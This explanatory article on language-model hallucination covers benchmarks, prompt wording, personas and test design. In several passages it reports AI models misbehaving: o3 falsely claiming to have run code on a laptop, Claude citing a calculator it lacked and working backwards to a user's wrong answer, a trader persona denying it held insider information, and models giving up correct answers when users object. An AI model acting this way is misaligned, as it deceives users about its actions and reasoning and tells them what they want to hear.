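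The models got all six answers right for about 66% of questions in TriviaQA and 32% in Natural Questions. They got none right for about 30% and 63%, respectively, and only 3% to 5% fell in between. So when these models gave the right answer at least once, they nearly always gave it every time, at least with the same prompt and a fairly low temperature. The figures don't show whether the wrong answers were as consistent, because six different wrong answers and six identical ones both count as none right.

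The researchers then took the questions that each model had answered correctly six times and asked them again with new introductions, in four styles:

- Truthful prompts told the model to be accurate.
- Persona prompts adopted particular voices. One example begins like a nervous person asking for help, with "I was kinda wondering if, uh, maybe you could help me".
- Alice–Bob prompts described two students preparing for a hard test. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions, and Bob tries his best. They only need to pass, and a guess is better than no answer. The text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
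- Realistic prompts resembled ordinary requests and standard advice on how to write prompts.

This table shows the percentage of known questions that the models now got wrong, averaged over the three models' separate results.

| Style of prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Truthful | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Persona | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| Alice–Bob | 5.6 | 11.7 |

The models did slightly worse with the Alice–Bob and persona prompts than with the others. More importantly, every style caused errors on questions the models had just answered correctly six times. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it named the Arctic fox. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

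The experiment doesn't show that the introductions alone caused these errors. The original prompts contained three sample questions with answers, and the new ones contained only one, which could make a small model less reliable. Choosing questions with six correct answers also selects some that a model got right partly by luck. A control with one sample question and no introduction would show how much of the error rate comes from the introductions. The Alice–Bob prompts also combine several changes, including Bob's lower ability, a low pass mark, encouragement to guess and spelling mistakes.

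The researchers checked whether the models held the answers. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on correct answers and on hallucinated ones, and added that difference to its activity while it answered. This steering, which supplied no outside facts, corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt style, but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The gap supports the division into known and unknown questions, though steering failed to correct most errors of both kinds.

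### How often a wrong answer is certain

*HACK* measures certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off between certain and uncertain that best separated correct answers from hallucinations. They used equal numbers of both, which made the cut-off stricter, so fewer hallucinations were labelled as certain.

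Even so, between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations on known questions were certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Withholding only uncertain answers would let all of these through. Certainty levels were no lower in Gemma 2 27B than in the 9-billion-parameter version.

Whether post-training makes a model more often certain when it hallucinates depends on the measure of certainty. By semantic entropy, the base Mistral model was certain in 20% of its hallucinations on Natural Questions, and the instruction-trained version in 31%. By first-token probability, the figure fell from 40% to 29%. But the cut-off for certainty also differs between models. About a fifth of the base model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained model's had a probability of at least 0.9. The instruction-trained model was often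 more sure of its wrong answers, and the count misses some of this because its cut-off is higher.

*HACK*'s version of semantic entropy also differs from the usual formula. It takes a plain average of −log p over the groups, so a group with one answer counts as much as a group with nine. If nine out of ten answers agree, the usual formula gives 0.33 and the plain average gives 1.20. One stray answer can make a fairly consistent model look uncertain under the plain average, and "semantic entropy" does not always refer to the same quantity across studies.

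High-certainty errors could be chance results of an imperfect measure, so the researchers checked whether the same questions produced them under different realistic prompts. With certainty measured by semantic entropy on Natural Questions, the overlap between prompts ranged from 13% to 27% across the models, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. If two prompts each produced 100 high-certainty errors, between 23 and 42 would be on the same questions, compared with between 8 and 19 for the random sets.

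This is good evidence that certain errors are not just noise. It also shows that most of them disappear when the prompt changes, so rewording a question can reveal errors that resampling misses.

Methods that abstain when the model is uncertain did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on those the model was certain about. This is partly because the researchers had selected these errors for their certainty. But classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did almost as well on these errors as on others. A version trained on extra examples of them beat the existing methods by one to five percentage points. These classifiers need access to the model's internal activity, so users of a commercial chatbot can't run them.

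*HACK* tested small models from 2024 and limited their answers to five tokens, so its percentages may not apply to current chatbots that reason or search the web. The distinction still applies, because resampling can't reveal an error that a model makes every time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model is right every time. Most benchmarks instead report how often a model is right on one try, or whether it is right at least once in several. The test, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, has 544 simple prompts with text or images, in 136 families of four closely related prompts.

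The scores are based on two similarly named measures, pass@k and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). A model passes the first if at least one of k answers is correct, and the second only if all k are correct. Kelly and colleagues took pass^k from earlier work on AI agents and extended it to families of prompts, so that a model must be right across repeated runs and related prompts.

The usual way to estimate these measures is to run a prompt n times, count the c correct answers, and work out what would happen if someone drew k of the recorded runs at random:

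pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model is right on five runs out of six, there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four runs, and C(5, 4) = 5 of them include only correct runs, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one in three.

| Correct runs out of 6 | At least one of 4 correct (pass@4) | All 4 correct (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
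| 4 | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% |

A model that is right half the time gets a perfect score on one measure and zero on the other. These are rough estimates for any single prompt. If the model's true success rate is five in six, four new runs will all be correct 48% of the time, but the formula gives 33% when five of the six recorded runs are correct. The number of correct runs varies, however, and over many such prompts the formula's estimates average 48%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power seems simpler, but it overstates reliability on average.

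Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every prompt family. Their scores for consistent success within families ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. The gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding consistently was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model and 80.1 for the least reliable.

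For the best models, occasional errors are enough to explain the gap. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would give four correct answers in a row 89% of the time. Rare errors add up, which matters for anyone who uses a model for the same job thousands of times. The weaker models could usually solve the problem but often failed to. In a chart of twelve models, all of them succeeded at least once in more than 98% of families, but the lowest score for consistent success was 18.6%.

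The gap between the family scores measures inconsistency, not error. A model that gave the same wrong answer on every run would have a gap of zero, so readers also need the scores themselves.

A question could start a family only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy for people, and the failure had to look absurd. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general, and it may be slightly unfair to the five models, because their mistakes helped determine which questions were chosen. Those models date from the first half of 2026. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models have improved significantly on the test over the past six months. Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models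 still get wrong.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the wrong answers are not fabrications. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each answer is in the image, and a model that reports five mugs instead of four has miscounted, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with the Ds. Extra reasoning helped much less on these visual questions than on text questions.

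Many of the text questions don't test knowledge of the world either. Thirteen families require a model to follow a restriction or format, eight require it to manipulate symbols by a rule, and three test basic arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues considered questions with false premises when they planned the exam, and a wrong answer to one of those could be a fabrication. But the headline scores combine all these errors, so they measure how dependable a model is rather than how often it makes things up.

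### Rewording, translation and the passage of time

A user who asks what seems like the same question twice may get different answers for reasons other than chance. The user may have changed the wording, or the company may have changed the model.

| What changes between runs | What a difference in the answers can mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the random choice of tokens | The model spreads its probability over several answers |
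| The wording or the language | The model can give the right answer only to some versions of the question |
| The date | The model, its search results or the facts have changed |

Each kind of variation includes the ones above it in the table, because sampling still affects the answers when the wording or the date changes. Suppose a model is right in nine out of ten runs with one wording and three out of ten with another. The difference between nine and three is probably due to the wording, and the one failure with the first wording is due to chance. With only one run of each, nobody could tell the effect of the wording from chance.

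*HACK* tested models with four styles of prompt, and the results suggest how much wording matters. Of the questions a given model knew the answer to but got wrong under at least one of two styles, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both. Some of that difference may come from sampling rather than wording.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, keeps its original questions separate from reworded ones. Another language model wrote up to ten new versions of most of the benchmark's 236 questions. The resulting 2,131 prompts produced 36,227 responses, which works out to one response to each prompt from each of 17 models. Because each model answered each version only once, the differences between its answers include sampling variation. The researchers left 14 questions out of the comparison because they had no acceptable rewordings. If rewording changes what a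 question means, a different answer is not an inconsistency.

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), 30 open models answered 3,300 multiple-choice questions in six European languages, and some chose different answers in different languages. A study by University College London and UNESCO found the same with questions about climate change. According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian report on the study, the same model gave different answers to almost half the questions depending on the language.

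That figure doesn't mean the models fabricated half their answers. Average accuracy fell outside English, by a few percentage points for some models and languages and by 10% to 16% for others. A model trained on mainly English text about a subject may fail to retrieve a fact when asked in another language. That failure is closer to *HACK*'s hallucinations on known questions than to an invented birthday.

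The climate study also tested what happens when a user argues. Fifteen models assessed common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. Accuracy didn't depend on whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic. But it fell by 30% to 35% after several rounds of confident objections, and in most cases the first objection, "I don't think that's right", was enough to change the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't repeat the test that SelfCheckGPT performs, because the follow-up becomes part of the prompt. Users would do better to ask the original question again in a new conversation.

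Changes over time are harder to interpret. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. But some answers changed from day to day, and in one case a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

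TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on Full Fact's findings, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It reports that when Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. It also reports that DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

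In both answers, the chatbots presented old facts as current ones rather than inventing them. England's women did win the championship in 2022, and Starmer had been prime minister. Gemini and Claude made the same mistake in some answers about asylum support, giving a rate of £8.86 a week after it had risen to £9.95.

One error did produce a new false figure. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result also includes arrivals on 1 August. The number looked precise and official, but no official source had published it. Gemini reached it through faulty reasoning about real data rather than by guessing, so its answer on another day could be right.

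Asking each question only once a day can't show why an answer changed. An answer that switches back and forth, like the football one, suggests chance or differences in what a search returned. If an answer changed once and stayed changed, the more likely cause is an update to the model or its sources. Asking each question several times a day would help separate these causes, because answers that differ on the same day can't come from a change in the facts and are unlikely to come from a new model.

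Full Fact defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is phrased differently. This standard is sensible for most of its questions, but sometimes the correct answer changes. A chatbot that named Starmer every day for ten weeks would have met the standard, even though its answer was wrong from the day Burnham took office.

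## Assigned roles and the model's account of itself

A persona is the character a model speaks as. A prompt can assign one, such as a tax lawyer or Sherlock Holmes. Otherwise the model speaks as the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. Personas are involved in three kinds of failure:

- A role changes factual answers. A model that normally gives the right date for a battle gets it wrong when told to answer as a historian.
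- A character says something that character could not know. Julius Caesar describes his favourite film.
- A model invents facts about itself. It claims to have checked a sum on a laptop that it doesn't have.

One influential theory holds that a chatbot is always playing a role, even when nobody has assigned one.

### Twenty questions without an object

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot, like an actor, gives the replies that would suit its character, which is described in its prompt and in the conversation so far. But an actor studies one part in advance, whereas at any point in a conversation many characters would fit what the chatbot has already written, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues call this a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them.

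They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the possible objects are a piano, a bicycle, a cat and a goldfish. If the model answers that its object isn't alive, only the piano and the bicycle remain. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model might name the piano. If the user regenerates that reply, the model might name the bicycle, which also fits the earlier answer. A person who had chosen the piano at the start would name it every time.

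The object changes, which is evidence that the model had not chosen one. Naming the same object every time wouldn't show that the model had chosen it in advance, because at a temperature of zero it would do so anyway.

Shanahan and colleagues also regenerate answers to distinguish invented ones, which should vary widely in meaning, from errors learned in training, which should stay much the same. A model playing a deceitful character might also repeat one answer, but it should tell different lies to people who know different things. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

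This test is useful but fallible, since some invented answers are also stable. Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models and leave open how well it applies after post-training. They also note that a model could easily commit to an object by writing it in hidden notes or in code in the visible conversation.

### When a model can keep a secret

Later experiments support the claim about twenty questions but show that it depends on what the model can store. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

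The models could keep a choice reliably once the text contained one. In another condition, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov instead let a model pick an option by sampling and left the pick in the conversation, later answers followed it about 99% of the time.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether private notes would solve the problem. In one task the model hosted Hangman, and in the other it played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was one of five candidates, which included the revealed one. A run passed only if the model had not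 already given the secret away, and if it confirmed the revealed candidate and rejected the other four.

The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, out of 50 for each figure. For the runs in the last column, the software made the model rewrite a short private note at every turn.

| Task and model | Visible conversation only | All private reasoning kept | Private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
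| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Patient, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Patient, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 56 |

The models reason before they reply, but chat interfaces normally discard that reasoning between turns, so a word chosen in the first turn is gone by the second. Baldelli and colleagues also documented this failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four existing memory systems mostly didn't help, because they store what appears in the conversation, and the secret never did. Private notes worked very well in Hangman and less reliably for the simulated patient.

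Some of the failed runs were not fabrications. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, and Qwen3 32B often revealed the patient's illness. GPT-OSS 120B came closer to fabricating in Hangman, where it often confirmed words it had no record of choosing. A patient whose illness changes could spoil a medical student's exercise without any visible error.

Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that an agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't answer according to a fixed secret while keeping more than one secret possible. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "dog", and the user guesses the letter C. The agent must say yes if its word is "cat" and no if it is "dog". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same probability of saying yes in each.

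The proof doesn't fully establish the theorem, because it assumes that the agent could have chosen either word. An agent that always chose "cat" would answer consistently without any memory, and the user still wouldn't know the word. The argument therefore rules out only secrets that vary from game to game. Shkolnikov's version is more precise because he denies only that a choice specific to one run existed before the model reported it.

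The lack of commitment in these games also doesn't extend to everything a model writes. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds that, within a single response, a model's internal activity settles on an answer before the answer appears in the text, even when the answer is wrong. A model that has not chosen an object three turns into a guessing game can therefore still, in other tasks, commit to an answer while it is writing the reasoning that leads up to it.

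Researchers also disagree about how many characters remain after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, but argue that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. One view is that the model is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, while the opposing view is that it has aims and plays the Assistant to serve them.

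*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a chatbot's default persona, the Assistant, to a single direction in the model's internal activity. It describes the model's position along that direction as somewhat fragile, because deliberate prompting or some ordinary kinds of conversation can move the model away from the Assistant. A trained chatbot therefore seems to have a usual character but can slip into others.

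### Truthful and untruthful sources

If a model imitates many kinds of writer, the accuracy of its answer may depend on which kind it is imitating. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to represent these sources as a group and do the same for unreliable ones. It would then infer from a question which group is likely to be writing and answer accordingly. The researchers call the group of reliable sources a truthful persona, using "persona" more broadly than for a single character.

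The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model. They first trained a simple classifier to predict, from Alpaca's internal activity as it processed a question, whether the answer it was about to write would be truthful. The best classifier scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, better than chance but far from reliable.

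They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers reduced it to 10%. Human graders were stricter but found the same pattern. They rated 32% of answers truthful before training, 58% after training on true answers and 7% after training on false ones. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement.

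Because the training answers didn't supply the facts needed for the test, Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training changed which persona Alpaca adopted. Alpaca may instead have learned to expect trick questions since, as they acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and "no" is often correct. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

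To test where such a persona might come from, the researchers also trained a tiny model on equations written by imaginary sources. Each symbol in the equations had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol might truly mean addition, so 3 and 2 would give 5, but some sources would use it for subtraction and write 1. In one version, two sources were nearly always right about every symbol and two were nearly always wrong. In another, each source was right about a different set of symbols. Classifiers could better predict whether the model's answers were true in the first version, where the reliable sources formed a recognisable group.

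In these experiments, Joshi and colleagues studied falsehoods that appear in the training data and explicitly excluded hallucinations that models invent themselves. A truthful persona can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday. It might lead the model to answer "I don't know" more often, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

People may tell a model that it is an expert in a subject so that it will imitate reliable sources and answer more accurately. *Principled Personas* (2025) sets a modest standard for such prompts, that the model should do at least as well as it would with no persona, but expert prompts often fail to meet it. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed and cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that personas did not reliably improve factual answers.

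*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve personas on six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with a long one. Expert personas also reduced scores for coding, mathematics and the humanities on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended answers. One small model correctly gave 35/36 as the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, but miscounted the possible outcomes when told that it was a mathematician.

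The same kind of prompt raised scores for writing, role-play and extracting information from a text, and a safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens habits a model learned in post-training, such as following a format, but interferes with recalling facts from pretraining. This fits many of their results, though scores for science and engineering also rose. They attribute that gain to better-organised answers, which the automatic judge scored higher.

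A fall of about four or five percentage points on MMLU is a reason not to use expert prompts for factual questions, but it doesn't measure confident fabrication. In a multiple-choice test the model picks from a list, so it doesn't invent specifics and can't abstain. *HACK*'s persona prompts are more direct evidence, because they produced wrong answers to open questions that the models had just answered correctly six times.

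A role can lead a model to deny a fact stated in its prompt. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, Gemma and Qwen played Alpha, an automated trader that had received a secret tip about a merger. He measured how strongly each model preferred "no" when asked whether non-public information had reached it. Giving Alpha the goal of maximising returns raised that preference by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when lying protected the profits, and by 3 and 4 points when lying would forfeit them. The role seems to have made denial more likely even when denial didn't serve Alpha's goal. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because the models didn't always represent the payoffs correctly.

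### A direction for hallucination

Researchers can also alter a persona, here meaning a trait that many characters could have, without changing the prompt. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also extracts such directions and defines the hallucination trait as making up facts or details to seem knowledgeable when the model lacks information.

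The method compares a model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't:

- Write five pairs of opposite instructions. For hallucination, one instruction in a pair might tell the model to invent details when it doesn't know, and the other might tell it to admit ignorance.
- Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
- Have another model score how strongly each response shows the trait, and keep only the responses that match their instructions.
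- Average the internal activity over each group of responses and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector:

v = average activity when inventing − average activity when not inventing

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activity at each step as it writes. A positive multiple pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away.

Anthropic's researchers did this with two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the hallucination vector made the models invent more on a separate set of questions. Some kinds of fine-tuning, including training on answers with mistakes in them, also moved the models in the vector's direction and made them hallucinate more. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the hallucination, but strong steering also lowered the models' MMLU scores. Adding the vector during fine-tuning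 worked better, because it supplied the shift that the flawed data would otherwise have trained into the model. The researchers then removed the vector when training ended.

The intervention shows that the direction can cause hallucination, but not that it causes the invented birthdays and book titles users usually see. The researchers obtained the direction by telling the model to make things up, so it may partly represent playing a character who bluffs. The "unknown entity" features described earlier, by contrast, respond to unfamiliar names without any such instruction. The strength of the persona vector just before a response did predict how much the response would show the trait, but mainly because it distinguished prompts that encouraged the trait from those that discouraged it.

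*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to base models, which don't follow instructions well. Its prompts describe a person called Alex and begin a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation, and the model completes the sentence. The four main traits are evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, so the results don't show whether pretraining already produces a direction for hallucination.

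### Characters who know the future

When a prompt asks a model to play a character at a particular point in a story, the model can be wrong even if what it says is true of the story as a whole. In the *Harry Potter* novels, Harry eventually marries Ginny Weasley, but a model playing him in his fifth year at school shouldn't mention his wife. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TimeChara*, call this kind of error point-in-time character hallucination.

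Their benchmark contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Some questions are about future events, such as "Who is your wife?" for Harry in his first year. Others test whether the character knows who was present at an earlier event. For instance, Ron saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas, but Hermione didn't. Still others have false premises, such as how Harry, who is in Gryffindor, came to be in Slytherin.

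The prompts included an instruction not to mention anything that happened after the chosen moment. GPT-4 Turbo graded the responses using a description of what the character should and shouldn't know. For a sample of 600 questions, the table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's responses that were consistent with the character's knowledge.

| Subject of the question | Instruction only | With hints |
|---|---|---|
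| Future events | 46.0 | 94.5 |
| Past events the character missed | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Past events the character witnessed | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| Other knowledge of the past | 65.5 | 68.5 |

The same model generated the hints. Before answering in character, it used a separate prompt to identify the book and chapter the question concerned and whether the event was in the character's future. If it was, the software added a reminder not to answer. If the event was in the past, the model used another prompt to check whether the character had been there.

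The rise from 46% to 94.5% shows that GPT-4o could usually identify the order of events but failed to use it when it answered in character. Similarly, models in the HAUNT study accepted film scenes that they had labelled false in an earlier check. The hints also caused some errors, when the model misplaced an event and made a character deny something they had witnessed.

Retrieval helps with many factual questions, but it could make this problem worse by giving the model information the character was not supposed to know. On questions about events after the chosen moment, GPT-4 Turbo was consistent 46.5% of the time without retrieved passages and 33.5% when the software supplied relevant passages from anywhere in the series. Limiting the passages to those before that moment raised the figure to 50.0%.

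These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The automatic judge also scored the responses with hints slightly lower on personality, because a character who says they don't know something reveals less of themselves. A developer who chose a role-playing model by its personality score alone could therefore end up with one that reveals later events in the story.

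### Actions that never happened

A model can also invent personal experiences for the assistant persona. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code when it had no tool for that. As Marks and colleagues recount, o3 sometimes claimed to have run the code on its own MacBook Pro. It also described mistakes it had supposedly made while using the computer, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

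Marks and colleagues also describe how a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute these statements to the many human characters in the training data. A programmer who has just produced a number probably ran code on a laptop, so a model imitating a helpful programmer may write that it did too.

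Transluce suggested causes more specific to reasoning models. OpenAI's interface discarded o3's private reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, the model had no record of what it had done. It could admit this or invent an account, and training that rewards correct results may do little to discourage invention. The same gap in memory makes it hard for a model to host a game of Hangman. Both explanations could apply, since missing records could explain why o3 invented something, and human characters in the training data could explain why it invented a laptop.

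A model can also describe its calculations wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

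The explanation is valid arithmetic, but it misreports how Claude got the answer. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from textbooks and people, while it learned a different method of adding during pretraining. The researchers could see the mismatch only because they had traced the internal computation, and a user who checked the explanation would find no error in it.

Anthropic's plain-language account of this research discusses whether a model's written reasoning shows the steps it actually took or is a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of a model arguing for a conclusion it already had. They asked Claude for the value of 5 × cos(23423) rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand as 4, though the correct answer is 3. Claude wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a value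 for the cosine that would produce 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the user's number. A similar trace for the square root of 0.64 showed Claude performing the steps it described, so the text alone may not reveal whether an explanation is accurate or invented.

Gemma and Qwen also invented reasons in Shkolnikov's experiments with secret choices. After a model had picked an option by random sampling, it gave an explanation that supported that option, even though there was no reason to report. When he put both a choice and a reason for it in the prompt, the models reported that reason.

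Developers have tried to train models to admit such failures. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken rules, and tried it on five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In 11% of cases it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened, which is roughly a fifth of the cases where its answer was sound. The reported shares add up to about 95%, so the 93% and the one-fifth are approximate.

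A confession is also an account the model gives of itself, but this kind is accurate more often than not. Confessions work best when the model has some sign that its answer is unsupported. A model won't confess to an error it doesn't detect, so Claude probably wouldn't confess that its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong.

### When a first-person invention is acceptable

Some first-person statements are false but harmless. A user who asks a model to play Sherlock Holmes wants to hear about his rooms in Baker Street, and a user who starts a game of Hangman expects the model to say it has thought of a word. A model that interrupted every story to explain that it has no body would be tiresome and no more informative. Anthropic's work on honesty training lists refusing harmless fictional role-play among the side effects that could make an honest model less useful.

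The main test is whether the user understands the statement as part of the fiction. Statements made as Holmes easily pass. "Our ancestors" is a borderline case, but few readers would conclude that Claude has parents. The vending-machine customer had not asked for a story and might have waited for someone in a blazer to arrive. The claim to have run code on a MacBook is worse, because a user would take it as a reason to trust the number.

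A user who asks a model to play a role doesn't accept everything the model invents in that role. A medical student questioning a simulated patient knows the fever is invented but relies on the illness staying the same. Someone who asks a model to answer as a doctor usually wants a doctor's knowledge and manner, and accepts at most that the model will pretend to have a medical degree. An invented study or dose in that answer is still a confident fabrication, because the user intends to act on it in real life.

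A user may also stop role-playing without saying so. If someone chatting with a fictional pharmacist asks whether two real medicines are safe together, the model should answer as it would without the role. It should do the same when a user sincerely asks whether it ran the code or is a person. It can be hard to tell whether a question is sincere, but staying in character by mistake could lead someone to take the wrong medicine, which is worse than briefly interrupting the story.

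## How to build and score a test

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model invents details about impossible meetings more often than about real ones. Asking a few times about a meeting between James Watt and Friedrich Nietzsche might produce a fabrication, but it wouldn't show that the impossibility caused it. The researcher needs prompts whose correct response is certain, similar prompts without the suspected trigger, and a marking rule fixed before anyone reads the replies.

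### Fixing the truth and writing controls

The surest way to know the correct response to a prompt is to build an impossible premise into it. For example, a prompt can ask about a meeting between Watt and Nietzsche, which could not have happened because Watt died before Nietzsche was born. A prompt about two people whose lives overlapped is riskier, because evidence that they met may still turn up. Each prompt should come with a short note explaining why it has no answer, as in *Refusing the Impossible*.

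The controls should differ from the impossible prompts as little as possible. One method is to take pairs of people who really met as the controls, then swap the partners to make the impossible prompts. Every prompt then uses the same question, "When did these two people first meet?"

| Impossible meeting | Real meeting |
|---|---|
| James Watt and Friedrich Nietzsche | James Watt and Matthew Boulton (1768) |
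| Matthew Boulton and Richard Wagner | Friedrich Nietzsche and Richard Wagner (1868) |

Boulton died four years before Wagner was born. Each name appears once in each column, so the fame of the individuals can't explain a difference in the results. However, the real pairs also appear together in many books, so a model might reject the impossible pairs only because the names look odd together. Real but unlikely meetings, such as Elvis Presley's with Richard Nixon in 1970, would help test this. A model that rejects those too is probably reacting to the odd pairing rather than the dates.

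People still need to check the finished prompts. For *Cancer-Myth*, specialist doctors reviewed 888 generated questions and rejected 303. In some of the rejected questions, the supposed correction made no sense for the patient, such as a recommendation to consider alternatives to surgery already under way.

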